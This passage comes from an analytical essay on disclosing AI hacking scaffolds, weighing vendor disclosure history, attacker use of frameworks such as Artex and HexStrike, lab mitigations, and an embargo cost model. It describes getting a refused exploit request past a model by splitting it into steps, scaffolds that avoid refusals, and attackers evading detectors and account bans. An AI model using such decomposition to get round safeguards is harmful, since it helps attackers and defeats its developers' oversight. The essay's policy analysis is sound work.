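Cisco said that Lynn had revealed no new flaw, only ways to do more with known ones. So it was trying to suppress a technique that would still be useful after any one flaw was patched. This makes the case unusually relevant to someone deciding whether to disclose a new scaffolding technique.

Reporting the flaw first didn't protect Lynn, and his employer, which had told Cisco about it, joined the lawsuit. Before telling a vendor, a finder needs to know who could stop publication, which may include an employer with a business relationship to protect. The legal risk has since fallen somewhat in the United States, where the Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, though companies can still sue.

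### A vendor that does nothing

Denis Tokarev, a Russian software developer, reported four flaws in the iPhone's operating system to Apple between March and May 2021. Apple fixed one in July but left it off the public list of security fixes. According to Tokarev, the company apologised and promised to add it, then released several more updates without doing so. In September Tokarev warned Apple that he would publish, waited, and then posted the three unfixed flaws with working code. About a day later, Apple replied that it was sorry for the delay and was still investigating.

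Months of private reports had achieved less than one public post. But the post left iPhone users exposed to three unpatched flaws, and any malicious app could have copied the code. A firm deadline in the first report might have got the same attention without that risk. A finder can reasonably trust a large vendor to keep a secret like this, because secrecy is in the vendor's interest. The vendor may still fail to act, and how it treated earlier reports gives the finder some evidence of whether it will.

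### Embargoes that leak

Meltdown and Spectre, the processor flaws for which Project Zero extended its deadline, show how hard it is to keep a big repair secret. Project Zero told the chipmakers in June 2017, and the companies planned to publish on January 9, 2018. The repair required changes to operating systems, including Linux, whose developers work in public. Outsiders noticed a large and strangely urgent change to how Linux protects its memory. In late December, an engineer at the chipmaker AMD explained on a public mailing list why AMD's processors didn't need the change, which gave a strong hint about the flaw. The Register, a technology news site, ran the story on January 2. The companies published the next day, before some of them had finished their patches.

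Nobody seems to have leaked on purpose, and many companies had kept the secret for seven months. The choice of whom to tell still caused problems. Intel later told Congress that it hadn't warned US-CERT, the government's cyber response team, because it knew of no attacks. Many smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws from the news and had to start work that their larger competitors had nearly finished. Those left out of an embargo do worst when it breaks, so a finder or coordinator needs a plan for telling them quickly.

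The 2025 attacks on Microsoft's SharePoint, which organisations use to share documents, look worse, though the cause remains unproven. In May a Vietnamese researcher broke into SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin and gave Microsoft the details. Microsoft released patches on July 8, but attackers had begun exploiting the flaws a day earlier. The patches were also incomplete, and the attackers got around them. They broke into more than 400 organisations, including the US agency that looks after nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China, two of which it linked to the Chinese state.

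Suspicion fell on a programme through which Microsoft gives security companies details of flaws shortly before it releases the patches, so that their products can block attacks from the first day. Dustin Childs, whose organisation runs the contest, said that members had received information on June 24, July 3 and July 7. The first known attacks also took place on July 7. Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked the details. Alternatively, the attackers might have worked out the flaws themselves, since it had been public knowledge since May that somebody had broken into SharePoint.

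CERT/CC shares with defenders early because doing so has a real benefit. But each company on the list has employees and contractors, and a government that can pressure it. The finder had chosen to trust Microsoft, but probably had no say over who else Microsoft told. Asking a recipient who it will send a report to is therefore as important as asking how it will store the report.

### A state that demands early notice

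Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies that make or sell network products in China to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it, usually long before a patch exists. The rules also forbid sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

The Chinese government soon showed that it expected prompt reports. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division followed the usual practice of coordinated disclosure by privately reporting a severe flaw, known as Log4Shell, to the maintainers of Log4j, a free component used in a huge number of programs. The next month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't told it about the flaw quickly enough.

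Reports meant for defence could end up with government hackers. In 2023, researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that the ministry's system shares reports with bodies including one run by China's main intelligence service. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that the rules probably explained why Chinese state groups were using more previously unknown flaws. Both findings make the fear credible, but neither shows that a particular report led to a particular attack.

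The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act also requires companies to notify the authorities within 24 hours, but only about flaws that attackers are already using. China's rule covers flaws that nobody has exploited, for which secrecy matters most.

After the SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stopped sending demonstration code in advance to partners in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. Someone who discovers a scaffolding technique can likewise check whether any recipient would be legally required to pass it on. Even an honest company may have such a duty, and its staff may be unable to say so.

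### Patches that nobody installs

Serious harm can also follow a successful disclosure if users don't install the patch. On March 14, 2017, Microsoft patched a Windows flaw for which the NSA had built an exploit called EternalBlue. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, which was among tools stolen from the agency. On May 12, the WannaCry worm used it to lock the files of more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The worm disrupted roughly a third of the National Health Service's hospital and other care trusts in England. Most of the victims ran Windows 7 and had not installed the March patch, which had been available for almost two months.

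People have reasons to delay installing patches. Bilge and Dumitras cite research from the period of their study showing that a typical Windows user had to deal with 14 separate update systems. An earlier study they cite suggested that over 10% of security patches had bugs themselves, and a hospital can't easily risk an update that stops its equipment from working. In November 2026 Project Zero stopped withholding vulnerability details for 30 days after a patch, assuming that attackers can work them out from the patch anyway. The WannaCry attackers didn't need to work anything out from the patch, because the exploit was already online.

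The NSA's role matters as much as the slow patching. According to The Washington Post, the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years before Microsoft learned of the flaw. RAND estimates that it isn't unusual for an exploit to last that long, so the agency could reasonably have expected nobody else to find it. But it misjudged the risk of theft, which rediscovery rates don't include.

In the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials from several agencies decide whether the government will report a flaw it knows about or keep it for spying. Someone who reports a finding to a government may therefore be giving it to people who would rather use it than see it fixed. It is safer to report to an office whose only job is defence, and to ask in writing whether it may share the report with intelligence agencies.

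## Is a scaffold more like a vulnerability or an attack tool?

A scaffold that depends on one company's hosted model is fairly similar to a software vulnerability, because the company can do something about it. A scaffold that works with any model is closer to an attack tool. No company can make it stop working, because attackers can run it with open-weight models that nobody can withdraw. Reporting it privately can still help a lab test its models and watch for misuse, but it won't lead to anything like a patch. Security researchers have usually published attack tools openly, and they still argue about whether that does more good than harm.

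### Who could fix a scaffold?

Coordinated disclosure suits an ordinary software flaw because one vendor is responsible for the software, the vendor can write a fix, and knowledge of the flaw is much less useful to attackers once users install the fix. Scaffolds often meet none of these conditions.

The lab that runs a hosted model is the obvious recipient of a disclosure, since every request passes through its servers. But a good scaffold rarely depends on one lab's models. Provos switched his scaffold from Anthropic's models to GLM 5.1 just by redirecting its requests through a gateway, according to the version of his post on APNIC's blog. The SNMP flaws of 2001 also affected many companies, but each vendor could at least repair its own products.

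If a model has open weights, there may be nobody useful to disclose a scaffolding technique to, although a company that hosts the model can sometimes block misuse. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who in May 2026 ran DeepSeek's model in Hermes Agent, a free general-purpose scaffold. The attacker used DeepSeek's own online service, so DeepSeek could have refused the requests or closed the account. The attacker could then have looked for another company that hosts the same model, or rented hardware to run it.

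A fix is hard to imagine because a scaffold helps a model plan, remember and check its work, which paying customers also want. A lab can't remove those abilities without making the model worse at programming, but it can judge what people are using the agent for. Anthropic does this for its model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. They sort cybersecurity work into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. A classifier based on the task may already cover a new scaffold that nobody has reported, in which case a report on the scaffold is most useful if it shows where the classifier fails.

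Some scaffolds do contain a part that a lab could fix. Provos once asked a model to write a working exploit so he could judge how serious a flaw was. It refused, so he divided the job into seven steps, and the model completed two before refusing again. A scaffold could divide tasks this way automatically, and that part of it would be a jailbreak, which a lab could treat as one.

Another difference is that once a computer is patched, knowing about the flaw is of little use against it, while a scaffolding technique loses value only when newer models no longer need it. Some techniques even become more dangerous with a better model. So the finder can't count on the recipient's work to make publication safe. Lynn's router technique likewise outlasted Cisco's fix.

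### What a lab can do with a private report

Even without a fix, a lab that receives the code, prompts and logs has several options:

- It can retest its models with the scaffold and compare the results with its danger thresholds. This is the most dependable benefit, because the lab needs nobody else's cooperation.
- It can search its records for people already using the technique, and add the pattern to its monitoring.
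- It can restrict who may use the model for certain tasks. Anthropic expects to block exploit writing and penetration testing on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit them to people it knows are legitimate.
- It can warn the people whom attackers would target. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw, which the group believes they found with an AI model. Google told the maker of the software and may have prevented the attack.
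- It can reconsider a release, by delaying a model or by keeping the weights of a new model private. Of these options, this is the only one that keeps an open-weight model away from attackers, and it works only before the weights are out.

Detecting a scaffold is hard because an agent looking for bugs to fix can behave much like an agent looking for bugs to exploit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hosted model handles a million agent sessions a day and 100 of them use a new scaffold for attacks. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of those attacks and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other sessions. It would flag 90 attacks and about 1,000 innocent sessions, so staff would have to examine about twelve sessions for every attack they found. The full prompts might let the lab build a narrower detector, which is a reason to send them and not just a summary. But an attacker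 could get around a narrow detector by rewriting the prompts.

Attackers also get around restrictions on accounts. Google's threat team found them registering accounts automatically and moving from one to the next. The attacker in Unit 42's case reached American models through a third-party proxy. OpenAI's safeguards still refused some requests, and before Unit 42 shared what it knew, OpenAI had disabled an account it believes belonged to the campaign. So a lab can sometimes catch an attacker without anyone reporting the scaffold.

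Unit 42 thinks such safeguards probably led the attacker to choose DeepSeek. A private report to OpenAI could likewise have led to restrictions only on OpenAI's models. Such restrictions still help if the remaining models are weaker. In this case the AI-run attacks failed, but Unit 42 attributes the failures to how the targets were configured, not to any weakness in the model, and thinks the attacks would have succeeded against less well-configured targets.

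### Why software norms may not carry over to AI

Before scaffolds were common, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. They noticed that AI researchers had borrowed both ideas and conclusions from the long debate over software flaws, and they doubted that the conclusions applied to AI.

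Shevlane and Dafoe's framework starts with how much publication helps attackers. Publication helps little if they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing of it elsewhere, or if they lack the skill or resources to apply it. The danger is greatest in the framework's "Goldilocks zone", where attackers are capable enough to use the research but not to have produced it.

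How much disclosure helps defenders depends on how many more people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how difficult and costly it is to spread. For an ordinary software flaw, the vendor can usually write a patch and send it to every user at little cost. Some misuse of AI works through people instead, for example by fooling them with fake text, and nobody can distribute a patch for that. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore concluded that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, but that nobody should assume the same of AI research. They recommended borrowing ideas from a wider range of fields and then writing rules that fit AI.

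Scaffolds for hacking fit their argument poorly, because the harm does come through software flaws, which people can patch. A finder who publishes a flaw-hunting scaffold gives maintainers a way to find their own bugs. The argument's conclusion applies more clearly to a scaffold that helps with biological weapons, where no patch exists. Even in cybersecurity, though, the report doesn't go to the people who must install the patches, and Provos has come to doubt that those people can keep up.

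The Goldilocks zone is also wider for a scaffold than for a research paper, because an attacker has to understand a paper and turn it into something that works, while a scaffold may be a program that anyone can download and run. The AI also supplies more of the skill that the attacker lacks. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who leads the company's simulated attacks, writes that less experienced attackers once had to read carefully, set up a lab and correct their mistakes before they could use a published technique, which gave defenders time to prepare. Models can now do much of this work, so the delay is shrinking. Fussell offers no measurements, but Unit 42 recovered a log of one example. DeepSeek's model searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for popular exploits, picked one partly because 258 users had starred it,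 and compared the affected versions with its list of targets.

Shevlane and Dafoe also proposed judging a whole strand of research together, since any single paper usually makes little difference. This suits scaffolds because a journal, a planning agent or a checking step might each improve an agent only slightly. Each designer could truthfully call their addition minor, but anyone can combine them. However, no finder controls a whole strand, and holding back one component while others publish theirs may achieve very little.

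The framework has no rule for weighing its factors against one another, so two people could use it and still disagree. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks uses similar factors but scores them. It rates how far a technique takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily attackers could get hold of it. Anthropic gives the example of an AI model that finds Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in Log4j. This would have been a serious gain for an attacker in December 2021, but it now scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

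Anthropic's severity scale is for jailbreaks, and if applied to scaffolds it would be a poor guide to how much good a private report can do. Anthropic may raise the severity of a technique if it has no near-term mitigation. A powerful scaffold that works on every model would therefore count as very serious partly because a lab can't fix it, which also makes telling the lab less useful. The scale also scores how easily attackers could obtain a technique, from lowest if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential to highest if it is public. Publishing a scaffold would therefore make it more severe on Anthropic's scale, whatever the lab does.

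### The case for publishing attack tools

If a general scaffold is an attack tool, the finder can draw on decades of argument over publishing such tools. Provos does this, citing Metasploit (a collection of ready-made exploits), nmap (which maps the machines on a network), Burp Suite (which tests websites) and AFL (a fuzzer). He writes that the historical answer for all of them was "to put the tools in defender hands".

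Provos also has practical reasons. Defenders waste time checking the many false alarms from tools that only suggest possible flaws, and a tool that demonstrates the attack shows them which flaws are real. He also thinks that restrictions mostly slow down honest users. His own request for an exploit was refused, but a well-funded attacker could have got one from an uncensored open-weight model without being refused.

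Publication can also help defenders recognise an attack. For *Advanced Pasta Threat*, Litvak (2020) built a program that extracted recognisable code patterns from dozens of published hacking libraries and searched for them in malware. In a conference talk, Litvak explained that defenders can write detection rules from public code, and that such rules had exposed real campaigns that had gone unnoticed. Something similar has happened with an AI scaffold. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* reports that the security company identified servers running CyberStrikeAI, a free hacking agent, because the program displayed its name on the network. A scaffold that one group kept to itself would have been harder to recognise.

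Provos's history is skewed in favor of publication, however, because the tools on his list all became standard equipment for defenders. It also shows what the security industry decided, not whether that decision reduced harm. Fussell mentions a less favorable example, Mimikatz, a tool for stealing Windows passwords that state hackers adopted almost immediately after its release.

The tools on the list also do different jobs. A fuzzer finds flaws, and a maintainer who runs it first can repair them before an attacker finds them. Metasploit uses flaws that somebody has already found. A defender can use it to check whether an attack would work, but still has to fix every machine, while an attacker needs only one unfixed machine. Tools that hide malware from security software help defenders even less, though the makers of that software can learn from them. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 follow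 roughly this order. The company aims to allow searches for flaws that other models could find, blocks exploit writing for now, and prohibits help with evading security software.

### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

In March 2021, GitHub tried to set a limit on the exploit code it would host, and then changed that limit. Hackers linked to the Chinese state were breaking into organisations through flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software, and a researcher uploaded code that demonstrated the attack. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took the code down. CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* reported that the removal immediately started an argument over when researchers should hold back an exploit and how websites like GitHub should govern their users.

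The security company Tenable complained in *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal prevented defenders from studying the exploit, while attackers went on breaking into Exchange servers around the world. The objection is good if the attackers already had working code, as the state hackers plainly did. It is weaker with respect to other criminals, some of whom may have been waiting for somebody to publish it. GitHub also had an obvious conflict of interest, since the code attacked its owner's product.

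GitHub then changed its policy, which The Hacker News (2021) attributed to widespread criticism of the removal. In June, GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) explicitly permitted "dual-use" security research, meaning work that both attackers and defenders can use. GitHub now assumes that people who post such work mean well. Its policy page allows the company to restrict a file that attackers are abusing very widely and delivering through GitHub itself. Even then, GitHub prefers to put the file behind a login, keeps the restriction temporary where it can, and lets the owner appeal.

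A finder who uploads a hacking scaffold today would probably be within these rules. But the rules reflect GitHub's judgment in 2021 that publishing such content is a "net benefit" to the security community. At that time, no one could give an exploit to an agent and tell it to look for victims.

### How attackers use published tools

Litvak wrote in 2020 that both sides had argued for years with very little evidence. His own study helped answer one part of the question, whether attackers use the tools. According to Information Security Buzz (2020), he gathered data on 129 open-source hacking tools and found that their users ranged from low-level criminal gangs to elite state groups. PortSwigger's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* reports that the most popular were remote-control programs and libraries for injecting code into a computer's memory. Attackers build these libraries into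 larger programs, much as a designer could reuse a journal or a checking step from a published scaffold.

State groups could surely have written many of these components themselves, but publication saved them the work. Critics of open release object to this as well as to arming novices, because withholding the tools could force attackers to develop their own. Litvak's map can't show how much work publication saved these groups, or how many attacks would have failed without the tools.

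Attackers have since taken up AI scaffolds quickly. In 2025, the security company Check Point reported that within hours of the release of HexStrike AI, a free framework, people on criminal forums were discussing how to use it to attack newly disclosed flaws. Some claimed that it cut the time needed from days to under ten minutes, but Check Point didn't show that the attacks worked. Google's threat team later provided firmer evidence when it found a suspected Chinese group using HexStrike and Strix, another public framework, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security platform.

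The scaffold CyberStrikeAI took longer to turn up in a real campaign, but still under three months. Its developer put it on GitHub on November 8, 2025, and Team Cymru saw little use at first. Between January 20 and February 26, 2026, the company counted 21 internet addresses running it. One belonged to an attacker whose AI-assisted campaign against Fortinet's FortiGate security devices Amazon had exposed. The Hacker News (2026) describes the attacker as probably Russian-speaking. The other 20 may include researchers trying the tool out.

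Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that by autumn Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen attackers in many sectors use frameworks built for authorised testing. The NCSC named Artex as the most prominent and listed five others. The attackers combined these frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC thought the tools gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get. But the attacks became faster, cheaper and more thorough.

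According to the same report, the frameworks make a lot of noise on a network, so they are easy to detect for now, and ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly everything the NCSC saw. AI is also helping software makers. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Linux developers fixed more than a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel in one month. But an NCSC official expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet reliable enough. A hospital can't tolerate an agent's mistakes on its own computers as easily as an attacker can tolerate them on somebody else's.

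One option between secrecy and open release is to sell or give a tool only to vetted users. The maker of Cobalt Strike, a program for simulating attacks, vets its buyers. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), a reply to critics of open release, objects that most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet still ran cracked copies. That shows many unvetted people get a tool once it becomes popular, but not how many attackers vetting stopped or delayed. Fussell expects more researchers to share their best work only in private groups anyway. He accepts that newcomers will find it harder to learn, and that companies that build detections from public research will need private partners.

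### Which analogy fits which technique

The right comparison depends on what the scaffold does and which models it works with. Provos's IronCurtain and AISLE's scanner look for flaws in source code, so they are closest to fuzzers. ARTEMIS attacks live networks, so it is closer to Metasploit. It also avoided refusals that stopped other agents using the same models. A finder could report the part that avoids refusals to the labs as a jailbreak and decide separately what to do with the rest of the scaffold.

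A general method, such as having agents keep a shared journal, is closer to the research that Shevlane and Dafoe had in mind than to a tool, and people can pass it on in a sentence.

| Technique | What a private report can achieve | Closest analogy |
|---|---|---|
| A trick that depends on a quirk of one hosted model | The lab can change the model or the service | Software vulnerability |
| Splitting a forbidden task into innocent-looking steps | Each lab can improve its own safeguards, but open-weight models stay exposed | Vulnerability shared by many vendors |
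| A scaffold that finds flaws in source code with any capable model | Labs can retest, and maintainers can search their own code first | Fuzzer |
| A scaffold that attacks live networks with any capable model | Labs can watch for misuse, and defenders can learn to recognise it | Metasploit |
| A scaffold or knowledge file for evading security software | Makers of security software can update their detection | Malware-hiding tool |
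| A general method that improves agents at most long tasks | Labs can correct their tests, but nobody can remove the method | Published research |

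## When does reporting privately first reduce harm?

Reporting a scaffolding technique privately before publishing it reduces harm if somebody uses the delay to make the technique less dangerous and attackers are unlikely to find it themselves in the meantime. People seem to reinvent simple scaffolds within weeks or months, so a long embargo on one achieves little. An embargo on a technique that is harder to reinvent can achieve more, but only if the recipient can act on the report.

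### A simple model of an embargo

A small model shows how these factors trade off. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the quantities in it.

Suppose a lab needs T months to prepare a mitigation that will stop the harm completely. If the finder publishes today, attackers do harm H each month until the mitigation is ready. Publication also gives defenders a benefit of B a month, because they can test their own systems with the technique. If the finder waits T months, defenders lose B × T, but attackers do no harm until one of them finds the technique independently, which happens at a rate of r a month.

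The chance that no attacker has found the technique after t months is e^(−rt). Adding up that chance over the whole embargo gives (1 − e^(−rT))/r, the expected number of months in which attackers lack the technique. The embargo reduces harm if H times this number is greater than B × T.

With a three-month embargo and r = 0.1, attackers lack the technique for 2.59 months on average. The embargo prevents 2.59H of harm but has a downside of 3B, so it reduces net harm if H is more than about 1.16B. With r = 1, attackers lack the technique for only 0.95 months on average, so H has to be more than about 3.16B.

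| Rediscovery rate per month | Chance an attacker finds it within three months | Expected months without it | Waiting pays if H exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26% | 2.59 | 1.16B |
| 0.3 | 59% | 1.98 | 1.52B |
| 1 | 95% | 0.95 | 3.16B |

Each extra month of silence prevents less harm than the one before, because attackers are more likely to have the technique already. With r = 1, even a permanent embargo would delay them by only one month on average. Waiting stops being worthwhile once H × e^(−rt) falls below B, which happens after ln(H/B)/r months. If the harm is twice the benefit, that is about seven months at r = 0.1 and three weeks at r = 1. At the faster rate, a finder should publish after three weeks even if the lab hasn't finished its mitigation.

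Reporting privately first works much better if the finder can tell when attackers have the technique. If the finder publishes as soon as they do, defenders never wait for something attackers already have, so the embargo reduces harm whenever H is greater than B, however fast rediscovery is. CERT/CC's practice of publishing early when attackers are already using a flaw fits this reasoning. A lab could watch its own logs for the technique and warn the finder, but it can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own machines.

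H should include only the harm that attackers couldn't have done with the tools they already had. The finder can make waiting less harmful by sharing the technique with some defenders during the embargo, though each extra recipient might leak it.

### If nobody uses the time

The calculation assumes that the mitigation will be ready on the same date whether or not the finder publishes. Suppose instead that the lab ignores the report, starts work only when the technique becomes public, and then needs three months. Publication then leads to 3H of harm whether it happens today or in three months. At r = 0.1, attackers who find the technique during the embargo add another 0.41H on average, and defenders lose 3B, so the delay makes things somewhat worse.

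Many cases will fall in between. Suppose a quarter of the misuse would go through hosted models that the lab can restrict, and the rest through open-weight models, where the embargo only delays the harm. The embargo then prevents at most a quarter as much harm. At r = 0.1, H must be at least 4.6 times B. For a scaffold that works with any model, a report to one lab may therefore be worth much less than the simple calculation suggests.

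If a new model will soon make the scaffold redundant, waiting helps even if the lab does nothing. Suppose the model is due out in six months. The scaffold's uplift will mostly end then, no matter when the finder publishes, so a three-month delay shortens attackers' benefit from about six months to about three. Attackers will be more dangerous once they have the new model, but not because of the old scaffold. The argument is weaker for attackers who can't get the new model.

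### How quickly do people rediscover scaffolds?

Nobody has measured r for scaffolds as researchers have for software flaws. Estimates of the chance that a software flaw is rediscovered within three months run from under 1% to about 20%, which implies a monthly rate below 0.1. The evidence for scaffolds is limited to individual cases and a few surveys of similar systems, but most of it suggests a higher rate.

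One early example is chain of thought, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose essay ARC Evals cited, several people came up with this independently within two months of the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model. That suggests about one independent discovery a month or more. But the idea was very simple, and people could start looking for it as soon as they had the model. A more recent example is the journal design that Provos and the developer of BoxPwnr both arrived at.

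The US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025, asking teams to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined the code of all seven finalists. All six teams that used a language model to produce test inputs for fuzzers had it write Python scripts that generate the inputs, although they could have asked for the inputs directly. Five teams built agents to identify suspected flaws. Only Shellphish had a model add notes to the code to guide the fuzzer towards interesting behaviour.

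So the rate depends heavily on the technique. Some ideas seem to occur to most people who work on a problem, while others occur to one team in seven. The finalists had the same goal and built on the same basic tools, so their systems were probably more alike than those of unconnected attackers would be. The comparison also doesn't show when each team had each idea, so we can't calculate a monthly rate from it.

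The number of people looking for such techniques has grown fast. In *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) found two papers from 2023 on agents for simulated attacks, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026. Many of the designs are alike. Two systems from 2025 both pair a language model with PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Others separate an agent that plans from agents that carry out the plan, much as the Illinois group did in 2024. Researchers read each other's papers, so some of the similarity comes from copying.

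In their survey, He and colleagues explain each major design change as a response to a particular weakness of earlier agents. People who use the same models run into the same weaknesses, so they have reason to look for the same solutions at about the same time. Rediscovery may also depend less on human designers in future. The newest systems in the survey are trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for attacks that work, and such agents have found strategies that nobody had documented.

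Attackers can also use a substitute without rediscovering anything. The attackers in the NCSC's November 2026 report had at least six frameworks to choose from. Besides Artex, Martin names Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. The agency added that "different tools come and go". *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) tests five more open-source systems. These lists don't show which techniques were invented independently, so they are weak evidence about r. But holding back another framework of the same kind would have kept very little from attackers, which means a low H in the model.

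A rate near 1 therefore seems reasonable for an idea that can be stated in one sentence, and a much lower rate for something like AISLE's private system, which was tuned for a year. Both rates are guesses. The public cases also exclude any technique that its only finder kept secret.

### A release that nobody could take back

The model leaves out that a finder can still publish a technique after waiting, but can't take it back after publishing. The developer of Artex, a framework that can turn any large language model into a hacking agent, tried to take it back after it appeared on GitHub in the summer of 2026. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the developer wrote on October 8 that malicious people had abused the framework, denied responsibility for their crimes and eventually took the code down.

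By then other people had copies. The FBI found that the framework was still spreading through modified versions, archives and a commercial edition. The news site 404 Media spoke to several people who were offering it to anyone (Cox, 2026, *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*). ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) summarises a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the code. Some of the panels belong to researchers and security teams.

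JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints the agency's alert, lists attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. In another campaign, attackers who had compromised a cloud backup service tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

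Not all of this harm counts towards H. The FBI says Artex lets people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks, while the NCSC says such tools provide no capability that a typical attacker couldn't already get. Both may be right, since Artex could have made attacks faster and easier even if other frameworks could do the same things. In that case, some of the attackers would have used another framework if Artex hadn't been available. Artex also had legitimate uses. TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* places it in a growing category of tools that security teams use to test their own defences.

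An embargo involving only AI labs would probably have achieved little, because Artex works with any model. Including security companies might have helped more, because the NCSC says these frameworks are easy to detect. A company with an early copy could have given its customers detection rules before the release, though customers might not have installed them in time.

### Christiano's case for sharing

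The benefit B covers defenders who run the technique on their own systems. In a 2023 essay, Christiano argued for a broader benefit, that sharing what AI agents can and can't do makes the world safer even if it also helps people build better agents. He meant sharing test tasks, results and frank accounts of an agent's strengths and weaknesses, as well as details of its design if they were small improvements and hard to separate from the results.

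Christiano's main reason was that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. A lab decides how closely to guard a model partly by how much damage a thief could do with it, and governments respond to what they believe AI can do. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent. He estimated that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the harm from speeding up AI, but called this a wild guess. He thought the harm was small because companies were already moving as fast as they could, and because such reports would teach outsiders much more than the people building agents, who already knew most of what the reports would contain.

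Christiano also doubted that faster progress on agents was harmful. If companies spend billions on training models and neglect agents, they build up what he called an overhang, a stock of easy improvements that somebody could later make all at once, when the models are already powerful. Making those improvements early leaves fewer for later. He guessed that speeding up AI by a day through better agents would slow it down by half a day later on. He also guessed that a day would be worth about twice as much by then, because researchers and governments would take the risks more seriously. On those figures the two effects cancel out. He thought the later slowdown could reasonably be anything from zero to 0.9 days, so the net effect could be harmful or beneficial.

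His last argument was that agents are a relatively safe way to build powerful AI, because they work in steps that people can read and because a good scaffold can bring a weaker model up to a given level of ability.

Readers objected to several of these points in the comments. One asked what would happen if a published analysis accidentally led to a large improvement, and thought the case for sharing would then need another look. Christiano defended sharing small improvements, which leaves a gap for someone who has found a powerful scaffold. Another reader thought the main question was what people would have done anyway. Testing a crude agent is fine if hobbyists are about to build it, but building a much better one than they would have tried isn't obviously an improvement. The rate r in the model accounts for part of this objection.

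A third reader pointed out that work on agents also teaches people how to build them. This reduces the overhang of unused capability in existing models, but it lets people exploit each new model sooner.

The longest dispute was about whether people would still be able to follow agents' reasoning. One critic saw little evidence that dividing up tasks helped, and expected developers to train agents by reinforcement learning on whole tasks, which would make their reasoning harder to follow. This critic still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall. Christiano replied that written reasoning and tools would become more important. He gave even odds that splitting a task among separate calls to a model would help about as much as written reasoning does.

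### How his premises have held up

The overhang argument is now weaker for general-purpose agents. Competent programming scaffolds perform about equally well, so publishing another design can't reduce an overhang by much.

Scaffolding may have more room to improve results in security. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, says that memory, the division of tasks and other design choices can affect results as much as the underlying model. ARTEMIS, for example, scored nearly three times as much as a simpler scaffold with the same model. But publishing a hacking scaffold gives the improvement to attackers immediately. It would be a mistake to apply Christiano's estimate of five to ten times to something like Artex, because he wrote mainly about the danger of AI systems taking over. His estimate weighed understanding against faster progress and made no separate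 allowance for criminals who use the published agent.

The critic's forecast of how developers would improve agents has been at least as accurate as Christiano's. In its 2024 tests, METR found a larger gain from OpenAI's further training than from its own scaffolding, and He and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as the latest phase in the design of hacking agents. Christiano was right that tools and written reasoning would remain important, but a better scaffold no longer looks like a clear alternative to more training.

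The premise about understanding has held up best, since labs still need to know how much good tools add to their models' capabilities. But they can also learn this from a private report. Publication extends that understanding to governments, rival labs and everyone else the finder didn't tell. Much of that benefit could come from publishing the scores, the test conditions and an account of where the agent failed, without runnable code. Christiano's reasons support that kind of publication more strongly than they support releasing a finished hacking tool.

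### What a summary can give away

Publishing results without code still carries some risk. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "information hazard" to any risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguished several ways this can happen, and three apply directly to scaffolds.

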